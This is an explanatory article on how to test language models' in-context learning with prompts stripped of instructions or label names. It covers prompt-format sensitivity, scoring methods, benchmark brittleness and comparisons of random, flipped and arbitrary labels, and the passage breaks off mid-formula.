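# In-context learning from underspecified prompts: testing language models without instructions or label names

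## What a prompt tells a model, and what can be taken out of it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Most prompts contain more than examples. A sentence at the top may state the task, and the answers in the examples are often words like "positive", which reveal the task even without that sentence. To find out what the examples themselves contribute, researchers have to remove these other cues. A small task, sorting phrases from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, shows what information is lost with each removal.

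Here is the task with an instruction and with label names. The model has to complete the last line.

```
Decide whether each phrase from a film review is positive or negative.
four-star movie -> positive
can't act -> negative
terrifically entertaining specimen -> positive
victim to sloppy plotting -> negative
not-so-funny ->
```

With label names only:

```
four-star movie -> positive
can't act -> negative
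terrifically entertaining specimen -> positive
victim to sloppy plotting -> negative
not-so-funny ->
```

With the instruction, but with "foo" and "bar" as labels:

```
Decide whether each phrase from a film review is positive or negative.
four-star movie -> foo
can't act -> bar
terrifically entertaining specimen -> foo
victim to sloppy plotting -> bar
not-so-funny ->
```

With foo and bar alone:

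```
four-star movie -> foo
can't act -> bar
terrifically entertaining specimen -> foo
victim to sloppy plotting -> bar
not-so-funny ->
```

The phrases come from SST2, a standard collection of film-review snippets with sentiment labels. One of the prompts printed in full in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) labels the same phrases "1132" and "peter".

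Someone who covers the four worked examples in the full prompt can still answer "negative". The examples add only the format, which is one lower-case word after an arrow.

A reader loses very little when the instruction is removed, because film phrases next to "positive" and "negative" can hardly mean anything but sentiment. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, use nearly the same case to point out that the inputs and the label words are enough to identify the task, however they are paired. The task would still be obvious if the labels were shuffled among the four lines.

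When the prompt combines the instruction with the labels foo and bar, a reader knows the question but not what each label means. Without examples, the reader would naturally answer "negative", which is not one of the labels. One example is enough to show the meaning of both, because if "four-star movie" is foo, then criticism must be bar.

With only foo and bar as labels, the reader has to compare the foo phrases with the bar phrases to work out what separates them. The likely guess is that foo marks praise and bar marks complaint, but a spelling rule also fits, since both foo phrases contain the letter e and neither bar phrase does. The spelling rule even gives the same answer for "not-so-funny", though more lines would soon rule it out. The reader also still relies on prior knowledge, because they already know what praise is and learn from the four lines only that foo stands for it.

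### The terms

Each worked line is a demonstration, which consists of an input followed by its label. The sentence at the top is the instruction. "Positive" and "negative" are label names, natural-language labels whose meaning hints at the task, while "foo" and "bar" are arbitrary labels. If each line had "Sentiment:" in place of the arrow, the prompt would restore much of the information lost by removing the instruction.

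*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses "in-context learning" much more broadly, for any use of earlier text that improves the prediction of later text. Following an instruction, playing a role or working out what a pronoun refers to would all count. The film task is in-context learning in the narrow sense, where a model picks up a relation between inputs and outputs from a few labelled pairs.

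A base model has been trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on tasks phrased as instructions, and these days usually other training too. *Represented but misread* (November 2026) compares six open-weight base models from four developers with their finished versions. The developers of one of these models, OLMo 2 7B, released a checkpoint after every training stage, so the paper also follows it through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer), then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. One version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Because "instruction-tuned" covers models with different training histories, a test report should name the exact checkpoint.

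A prompt can ask for the capital of Egypt by listing other countries with their capitals (Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, France and Paris) or by instructing the model to map a country to its capital. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods and concludes that learning from demonstrations is the more basic ability, because base models have it, whereas following instructions requires later training. This contrast is slightly overstated, since Lampinen and colleagues note that base models also respond to instructions to some degree, and that a task description alone sometimes works nearly as well as a set of demonstrations. Still, removing the instruction would probably reduce an instruction-tuned model's performance more than a base model's.

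Base models can label sentences correctly without an instruction. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three base models of three to four billion parameters a dozen sentences labelled foo or bar, some about pleasant evenings and some about bad meals. The models labelled the next sentence correctly, although pretraining had not taught them what foo meant.

### Two meanings of "underspecified"

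Researchers call a prompt underspecified in two quite different situations, and results from one do not carry over to the other.

In the literature on in-context learning, an "underspecified" prompt is one that lacks a cue. Wei and Zhou (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, a blog post on the work of Wei and colleagues, use the word for prompts without instructions or without natural-language labels. The demonstrations in these prompts still determine the task. A prompt with no instructions and only "foo" and "bar" as labels is harder than the full prompt, but a careful reader can still find the right answer.

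Software developers mean something else by underspecification. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. For example, the prompt for a travel adviser built on a language model might set the tone and forbid bookings but leave open whether to remind travellers about visas or warn them about the weather. The model's default behaviour is often what the developer wanted. In 41.1% of the cases that Yang and colleagues measured, on models from 2024 and early 2025, the output met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This success comes from the model's defaults, since a closer reading of the prompt would not have revealed the missing requirement.

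The same gap is more serious for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 fully described tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or left them out altogether. In one variant a request to count the lines of a file names the file and never mentions what to produce from it. Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints barely changed completion but cut compliance with the intended rules by 73.0 points. In such cases an agent has to ask, search or guess. (Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so some of the unfinished tasks reflect sensible pauses.)

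The two situations differ in whether a careful person could work out the answer from the prompt alone. Without its four demonstrations, the foo/bar prompt is only "not-so-funny" and an arrow, which nobody could answer. So the same template can fall into either situation, depending on whether it includes demonstrations. From here on, unless noted otherwise, "underspecified" describes a prompt that is missing a cue but whose demonstrations still convey the task.

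### Why anyone takes the cues out

A model that scores 95% on film reviews with the full prompt may have worked out the task from the demonstrations, or it may have read the instruction and ignored everything else. The score would be the same either way. Wei and colleagues first made this argument about training, observing that a model never has to use the demonstrations during instruction tuning because the instruction and the label names already define the task. The argument applies equally to testing, and they based their evaluation on it, using the same four combinations of cues as the film example.

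Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, offer a way to put the redundancy into figures. They treat the model as weighing up which task it faces, with each part of the prompt as a piece of evidence:

P(task | prompt) ∝ P(task) × P(instruction | task) × P(query | task) × P(demonstration 1 | task) × … × P(demonstration N | task)

The instruction changes the odds between tasks only once, even if the prompt repeats it before every line, while each new demonstration changes them again. In an invented example that ignores evidence from the query, "judge the sentiment" and "name the topic" start at even odds. The instruction multiplies the odds in favour of sentiment, the right task, by 1,000, and each demonstration multiplies them by 3. The instruction alone raises the probability of the right task to 0.999. Adding four demonstrations multiplies the odds by 81 and raises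 the probability to 0.99999, a gain too small to show up in an accuracy score. Without the instruction, the same four demonstrations raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.988, so their effect is easy to see.

Arbitrary labels also make the demonstrations less informative. "Positive" suggests sentiment the first time it appears, whereas "foo" doesn't help until there are examples labeled "bar" to compare it with. The formula describes the stripped prompt less well than the full one, because it covers tasks that appeared in pretraining, and "write foo for praise" is unlikely to be one of them.

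Measurements confirm the redundancy. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on SST2 with ten wordings of each kind of prompt. They let the model write freely and searched its text for a label. When prompts included an instruction and a list of the possible labels, mean accuracy was 91.26% both without demonstrations and with two per class. With minimal prompts that had neither the instruction nor the list, the same number of demonstrations raised accuracy from 14.22% to 58.13%. Part of that increase is due to format, because a model given so little information often keeps describing the film instead of giving a label, and a missing label counts as an error. The demonstrations also still used label names. The result is therefore good evidence that an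 instruction can hide the effect of demonstrations, but it gives little reason to think the model learned anything new from them.

Results in mathematics are similar. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, told models to reason step by step and added worked solutions as demonstrations. For the Qwen2.5 models, which were strong at the time, the solutions helped set the format of the answer but did not improve the reasoning. Replacing half of the demonstration text with "XXX" mostly did little harm, which suggests that the models made little use of the demonstrations. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B did improve with worked solutions. How redundant the demonstrations are therefore depends on the model as well as the prompt. The stripped test may be more necessary for stronger models, because they can do more with the instruction alone.

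A correct answer shows that the context was useful but not how the model used it, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Copying to Composition*. This is still true when the cues are taken out, and the letter e in the film example is a small case of it. To see how models use the context, the paper tests them on a task in which two ways of using the prompt lead to different answers. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words and demonstrates three of the four possible combinations, and the model must give the fourth. A model that copies the most similar demonstration gets it wrong. About a third of the 17 models tested preferred the copied answer.

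People usually write instructions, so a test without them measures a situation few users will meet. The full prompt is the right test for someone choosing a model to sort film reviews. Testing without instructions or label names matters when the model cannot know what the labels mean, such as when a company files its support tickets under in-house codes. It also matters to anyone who wants to claim that a model learns from examples.

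Pan and colleagues distinguish task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations only to identify a task it already knows, as it can when film phrases appear beside the word "positive". In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from inputs to labels from the demonstrations, such as "foo" for praise.

To tell the two apart, a tester should first account for wording, because small changes in phrasing or layout also change scores and are easily mistaken for the effect of a missing cue. The tester then chooses the prompt conditions, picks demonstrations and labels that make the task learnable without giving it away, and sets a rule for scoring the answers. Once these choices are fixed, it is worth comparing the result with those of other models and looking inside the model to see how it used the demonstrations. The last step is to improve the model,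 for example by symbol tuning, which means fine-tuning it on demonstrations that have arbitrary labels and no instruction.

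## How far scores move with wording and format

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when the same task is prompted differently. Deleting the instruction might lower a model's score on the film reviews by eight points, but on some models, replacing the arrow with a colon would change the score just as much.

Testing a model with one version of a prompt is rarely enough, especially when the prompt is underspecified. Pecher and colleagues collected ten prompts without an instruction for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 20 points across these prompts, compared with less than one point across ten prompts with an instruction. A separate question is whether a long search for the best-scoring wording is still worthwhile. Recent results mostly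 favour adding facts and criteria that the model could not guess, and give less support to elaborate phrasing.

### The first warnings

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) reported that the model did better with more demonstrations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, suspected that part of this gain came from poor wording in the prompts without demonstrations. They had two sizes of GPT-3 translate French into English and scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. On the larger model, OpenAI's format scored 18.7 without demonstrations and 27.9 with ten. A simpler prompt, with "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 without demonstrations.

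Adding one demonstration to the plain prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as the start of a story and continue it. With ten demonstrations, the score rose back to 33.4. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations often just help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned, which is close to what Pan and colleagues later called task recognition. The evidence was thin, since it came from one language pair, and on the smaller model the plain prompt scored lower than OpenAI's format with ten demonstrations (23.5 against 25.1). OpenAI's published score with 64 demonstrations, 38.3, was also higher than any in the new experiment. Still, the result shows that comparing demonstrations with a poorly worded prompt without them can make the demonstrations seem to teach the model more than they do.

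Researchers often tried several wordings and kept the one that did best on a large set of labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that this no longer tests what a model can do with only a few labelled examples. They tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about twelve candidate wordings and only five labelled examples. To choose a wording by cross-validation, they hid one example, put the other four in the prompt, measured the probability the model gave to the hidden answer, and repeated this for each example. They also tried a variant that predicts each example only from those before it.

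Both methods closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen wording had only about a 56% chance of beating the average, and roughly a quarter of the choices lowered accuracy by around 13%. On the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. A hand-tuned prompt's score therefore depends partly on the labels used in the tuning, and a fair test of learning from four demonstrations can't use a few hundred more labeled examples to pick the template.

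Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout. They took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed, and varied capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options. In the film task, the same demonstration might look like any of these:

```
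Review: four-star movie || Answer: positive

REVIEW - four-star movie || ANSWER - positive

review: four-star movie
answer: positive
```

They called the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy the spread. Running every format on every item would take too much computation, so their program uses half its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of items and gives more batches to the formats that look most extreme so far.

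With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B. Format still affected scores with larger models, more demonstrations and instruction tuning. It could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items.

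The spread is the maximum score minus the minimum, so testing more formats can widen it but never narrow it. The 76-point spread comes from one extreme case, and the median is a better guide to what to expect. Sclar and colleagues' recommendation that researchers report a range over plausible formats has held up better than the 76-point figure.

### How much of the spread comes from scoring

Most of these early figures rest on label-probability scoring, which counts the candidate label with the highest probability as the model's answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that this method and rigid answer matching had created much of the sensitivity. If a model would normally begin its answer with "The correct option is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first word may be a poor guide to which option it would choose.

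They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, each with twelve templates that GPT-4o helped paraphrase. With label-probability scoring, Gemma-2's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates on a scale from 0 to 1. The deviation fell to 0.005 when Gemma-2 wrote its answer freely and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the right one.

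Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and computed the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the same four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92. A rise this large is hard to dismiss, although a ranking of four models is coarse, and swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8.

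The improvement was smaller on the harder questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark, where agreement among the four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's main figure for this benchmark is 0.90, but that includes three proprietary models that could not be scored by label probability. Those three were well ahead of the others on ARC-Challenge, and a wide gap between two groups of models makes any ranking look steadier.

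The experiment also changed two things at once, since the models wrote freely and a judge read what they wrote. A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent gave a rank agreement of 0.96, the same as the judge.

Human annotators then checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions were answered either correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% were that consistent, so the verdict changed with the template for nearly half of the questions. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that prompts hardly matter, which is fair for average accuracy but too strong for any single hard question.

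### How much comes from a missing instruction

In February 2026, Pecher and colleagues offered another explanation, which is more directly relevant to stripped prompts. They argued that many studies had measured sensitivity with prompts that gave the model no instructions. They compared minimal prompts with instruction prompts on three datasets, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of three LLaMA models.

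The results below all use label-probability scoring and give mean accuracy with the standard deviation across ten prompts. AG News is a set of news items in four categories.

| Model and task | Minimal | Minimal, two demonstrations per class | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B base, SST2 | 69.21 ± 7.25 | 75.07 ± 20.02 | 85.37 ± 4.28 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B tuned, MMLU | 51.24 ± 20.67 | 66.73 ± 2.38 | 68.86 ± 0.73 |
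| LLaMA-2-13B base, AG News | 60.45 ± 7.62 | 76.78 ± 1.34 | 49.44 ± 3.81 |
| LLaMA-2-13B tuned, AG News | 61.57 ± 3.78 | 75.47 ± 1.39 | 70.36 ± 1.33 |

The MMLU row fits the argument best. Without an instruction, the score depends heavily on the template, and adding either an instruction or a few demonstrations makes it more stable. This mostly helps anyone testing stripped prompts, because such tests always include demonstrations. But demonstrations can also make scores less stable. In the first row, two demonstrations per class raised the base model's mean accuracy on the film reviews but nearly tripled the deviation.

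AG News is the main exception, since all three base models did worse on it with an instruction than without one. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models, and the probabilities they report suggest one possible problem. With instruction prompts, LLaMA-2-13B gave the label for science and technology an average probability of 0.0004, while every other label got at least 0.014. A model that almost never chooses one of four equally common categories loses close to a quarter of the possible score, even if it otherwise follows the instruction.

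Some of these results also need caution because adding demonstrations to a prompt with an instruction barely changed the scores. On AG News, LLaMA-2-13B went from 49.44% to 49.41%, and its tuned version from 70.36% to 70.37%. Eight extra news items would normally shift the scores by more than that. Similarly, the SST2 accuracy of 91.26% was the same with and without demonstrations. The instruction may have made the demonstrations redundant, or the demonstrations may never have reached the model in those runs. On MMLU, the scores for instruction prompts did change.

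Minimal prompts also left the labels with very little probability. On AG News, the base LLaMA-3.1-8B gave each correct label name an average probability between 0.00005 and 0.00025, so label-probability scoring compared options that the model would hardly ever have written. Across prompts, higher label probabilities went with higher accuracy, with correlations of 0.757 for LLaMA-3.1, 0.532 for LLaMA-3.2 and 0.337 for LLaMA-2. A tester can compute this average for each template without extra model runs and treat a low value as an early sign that the template is failing.

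To find out where the failure arises, Pecher and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from the activity of a single layer. In the middle layers, probes did nearly as well with minimal prompts as with instructions or demonstrations. Their accuracy peaked around layer 20 and fell towards chance in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can solve the task internally but fail when they produce the output. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a probe learns from many labelled examples and so can distinguish praise from complaint in a layer even if the model has not identified sentiment as the task.

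A missing instruction also can't explain all of the earlier findings. Pecher and colleagues list Sclar and colleagues' work among the studies with underspecified prompts, but Sclar and colleagues began each prompt with the task's instruction. They still found the spread of 7.5 points, using older models and mostly label-probability scoring.

### Typos, padding and paraphrases

The broadest recent test, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026; revised October 2026), includes two proprietary models from late 2025. It alters the questions of well-known benchmarks without changing the right answer. Some alterations damage words, through typos, missing small words, stray spaces, or merged and split words. Others pad the prompt with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end, add material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, or use GPT-4o to paraphrase the question.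 The default setting puts typos in about half the words, but a judge model that checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest kinds of damage found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

Their measure of brittleness starts from a table with a row for each item and a column for each version of the prompt. A cell, Y, holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of all the cells splits into two parts:

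Var(Y) = variance between items of their average score + average over items of the variance between prompts

The first part reflects some items being harder than others. The second reflects the same item coming out right under one prompt and wrong under another. Brittleness is the second part divided by the total. Three items under two prompts are enough to show the calculation:

| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average | Variance between prompts |
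|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Half of the six cells are 1, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. The averages 1, 0 and 0.5 have a variance of 1/6, and the variances in the last column average 1/12, which together make 1/4. The prompt share is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or one third.

If we add an item D that is answered correctly only under the second prompt, both prompts score exactly 50%, but the prompt share rises to one half. Brittleness can be high even when accuracy doesn't change, because brittleness counts every changed answer, while in accuracy some changes from right to wrong are offset by changes from wrong to right.

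By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper bounds because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the measure counts any variation between runs of the same prompt as an effect of the prompt. The shares also depend on which alterations were used, and harsher ones would raise them for every model.

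The losses by type of change are easier to interpret. Each figure is in percentage points and averages six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no demonstrations.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original prompt | 78.64 | 73.97 |
| Loss from damage to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Loss from padding | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Loss from added material | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Loss from paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

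For each type of change, Romanou and colleagues report only the version that lowered scores most, so the figure for damaged words is the worst of six and the others are each the worst of three. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from runs of extra spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.28 points, and spaces around punctuation by only 0.19.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it can do. Every change except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points, even spaces around punctuation. Because the loss depended so little on the kind of change and each condition had only one run, it is hard to interpret. Resampling the six benchmarks also gives a wide 95% interval for the loss from paraphrase, 0.7 to 12.4 points. Both models now have successors.

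Marks that a person would ignore strongly affected the scores of some open-weight models. Adding five quotation marks at each end lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without demonstrations and 27.3 points with them. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even a swap of two neighbouring models. Rankings were generally steadier when prompts included demonstrations.

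Hua and colleagues found that modern models hardly react to the template. Most of the apparent conflict with these results arises because the two papers tested different changes. Hua and colleagues reworded clean prompts and never added typos. When Romanou and colleagues paraphrased questions, Claude lost 0.4 points and the three Qwen3 models lost between 0.5 and 1.2, which agrees well with the earlier paper. The large losses come from damaged words and odd padding. They show how a model handles messy input, but are much weaker evidence of whether "Decide whether" works better than "Determine if".

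The two papers also report different measures, one how much average accuracy moves and the other what share of answers change, but these can be put on one scale. Hua and colleagues give the agreement between their twelve templates as Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance. When answers are scored as right or wrong, the prompt share equals (1 − kappa) × 11/12. Their kappa of 0.77 for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge gives a prompt share of about 22%, and their 0.67 on GPQA Diamond gives about 30%. These are close to the later paper's figures for proprietary models, though they come from a small model and the less damaging kind of change. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge still stayed within half a point because its changed answers nearly cancelled out.

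GPT-5's losses from paraphrase are still inconsistent with it being a robust model. Romanou and colleagues read each answer from a marked field in the output without a judge, so a model that reasoned correctly but left out the field got no credit. Hua and colleagues warned about this kind of scoring failure, which may explain part of the losses in the smaller models. Reasoning in writing before answering helped little, cutting Claude's average loss under the three most damaging word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

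On open-ended tasks, models can also fail by copying errors from the prompt into their answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, damaging words in the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the broken words into its code, which then failed to run. A prompt without instructions or label names can lead to the same kind of copying. The model has only the demonstrations to go by, so a stray space in one of them can end up in its answers.

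### Does prompt engineering still pay?

The case for writing longer prompts is strongest when the model lacks information. In May 2025, Yang and colleagues tested 60 plausible user requirements, stating each one in some prompts and leaving it out of others. The models reliably met unstated requirements in 41.1% of cases overall. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as a warning about bad weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average.

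Relying on defaults is also risky when the model changes. After an update, performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the output became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who had relied on skimmable output without asking for it would have had no warning.

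Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, so stating every requirement doesn't reliably fix underspecification. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama-3.3-70B met 79.7%. Some of the drop came from conflicts, such as between a request for skimmable text and other rules about layout, but some had no obvious cause. General-purpose tools that rewrite prompts automatically gave small gains on two tasks and a small loss on a third. Yang and colleagues got an average gain of 4.8% from tools that checked each requirement separately. One of these tools left out requirements that the model already met by default, which shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Newer models may follow long lists better, but the method of testing which requirements a prompt needs doesn't depend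 on the model.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results, though each in a particular setting. *ArguAgent* (2026) describes a system for scoring students' arguments in science lessons. Changes to the prompt produced 89% of the improvement in scoring, and newer models produced only 11%. The useful change was adding five scoring principles that captured what experienced graders know. With the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini and the much later GPT-5.1 agreed with human graders almost equally well (0.686 and 0.687, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compares raw prompts with prompts improved by a checklist or by clarifying questions, on four kinds of task and three systems. It also finds that simple structure helps.

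Elaborate instructions about how to think have done less well. ARC-AGI-2 resembles a stripped test more than most benchmarks do, because its visual puzzles require a solver to infer a rule from a few examples. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the best prompt contained the puzzle, one sentence of context and a request to explain the reasoning. It consistently beat prompts that prescribed stages and prompts refined after studying failures. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning technique with a perfect score in a 10-line prompt may score zero in a 60-line one. Asking a model to reason step by step produced large gains mainly in mathematics and formal logic, according to a review of more than 100 studies cited in *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026).

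In a product, it is therefore useful to write down criteria the model wouldn't otherwise have and to test whether each one is needed. A stripped test should leave them out, because every added criterion is a cue. The tester should write plain templates, check them for errors, and put the remaining effort into running more of them.

### How many prompts to run

Running several templates is better than choosing the best one from a pilot. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, scored 20 prompts on random subsets of two benchmarks with three small open-weight models. Bad prompts stayed near the bottom, but the top prompt kept changing. Even with 200 items in each subset, the same prompt ranked first in both subsets in at most 30% of comparisons, and this never happened for one model on MMLU. Du and colleagues also tried subtracting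 a penalty for unsteady scores before choosing a prompt. This improved results in some settings, such as one model on 50 maths problems (0.312 with the penalty, 0.228 without), and made them slightly worse in others.

Ten templates per condition is a reasonable start. Sclar and colleagues and Pecher and colleagues used ten, and Hua and colleagues found that twelve gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than a hundred. The pilot then shows whether ten are enough. If scores have a standard deviation of s across K templates, the standard error of their mean is s/√K, so a standard error of e requires about (s/e)² templates. To detect a difference between two conditions, e should be no more than about a third of that difference.

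In the MMLU figures from Pecher and colleagues, the number of templates needed varies widely with the prompt format. Suppose a difference of six points matters, so that e is two points. Minimal prompts without demonstrations have a deviation of 20.67 and would need 107 templates. With two demonstrations per class, the deviation is 2.38 and two templates would be enough. Prompts with an instruction would need only one. A tester who finds a deviation of 20 points should read some of the model's answers before writing another hundred templates, since the scoring method may be at fault.

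At 70% accuracy, a test of 200 items has a standard error of about 3.2 points from the choice of items alone, and adding templates does not reduce it. Using the same items in every condition removes part of this error from the comparison. Using the same layouts helps similarly, because the tester can then compare each stripped prompt with its own full version. The order of the demonstrations also affects scores, so testers should vary it separately from the layout.

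*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A report on a stripped test should include every template, the exact model version and the scoring rule. For each condition, it should give the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest scores, and the share of items whose answer changed between templates. If the test compares two models, the report should also give the number of templates on which each model scored higher.

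## Choosing the prompt conditions to compare

A score from a stripped prompt is hard to interpret on its own. For comparison, a tester can keep the inputs the same and change the instruction and the labels. Here are the four demonstrations from the film task with four kinds of label.

| Phrase | Correct | Random | Flipped | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four-star movie | positive | negative | negative | foo |
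| can't act | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| terrifically entertaining specimen | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| victim to sloppy plotting | negative | positive | positive | bar |

Each kind can come with or without an instruction, which makes eight conditions.

Correct labels leave both the label names and the pairing of inputs with labels in place. Random labels keep the names but break the pairing, so a model can still tell that the task is about sentiment but can't learn from these lines which phrases count as positive. (In a task with two classes, about half of the random labels are right by luck, as they are here.)

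Flipped labels use the usual names consistently but swap their meanings, so the model's predictions can match either the normal meaning of "positive" or its use in the demonstrations. Arbitrary labels are also paired consistently with the inputs, but their names have no meaning related to the task.

An instruction adds the most information with arbitrary labels, where nothing else names the task.

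### What recognition and learning predict

Suppose one model can only recognise tasks and another can only learn them from the demonstrations. The first identifies the task from the instruction or the label names and answers using what it learned in pretraining, regardless of how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. The second learns the mapping from inputs to labels from those pairs, regardless of what the labels mean. Suppose also that each model is right 90% of the time when its method works, and that the two classes are equally common. With flipped and arbitrary labels, an answer counts as right if it follows the demonstrations.

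| Labels | Model that only recognises | Model that only learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | 10% | 90% |
| Arbitrary | 50% | 90% |

An ordinary test with correct labels can't distinguish these models. Adding an instruction doesn't change any of the figures. The recognising model can already identify the task from the label names, and when the labels are arbitrary, the instruction specifies the question but not whether "foo" means praise, so the model still has to guess.

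The 50% for random labels is an average over many draws. With four demonstrations, one draw in 16 makes every label correct, which is the same as the correct-label condition. The tester should therefore draw new labels for each test item, or at least repeat the test with several draws.

Real models fall between the extremes. One that recognises on 60% of items and learns on the other 40% would score 90% with correct labels, 74% with random, 42% with flipped and 66% with arbitrary ones. The 42% looks like a failure, although the model followed the pairs on 40% of items. Inferring these shares from one score is risky, because a model may rely more on the pairs when the label names don't help.

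### The dispute over random labels

The random-label condition became well known through a surprising result in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). They scored each model in two ways and counted the combinations as 12 models. Direct scoring compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, while channel scoring compares the probabilities of the input given each label. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, or six for the two largest models, with 16 demonstrations per prompt.

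Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection had a larger effect, lowering scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Under direct scoring, models did 5 to 16 points worse with random English words as labels than with random labels from the task. Unlike the labels in the arbitrary-label condition, these words had no consistent relation to the inputs, so there was nothing to learn from them.

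Min and colleagues took their findings to suggest that models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels. But random labels had some effects much larger than the averages. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news phrases. And under direct scoring, several of the smaller models barely beat guessing on many classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

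Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at datasets one by one. They varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct labels

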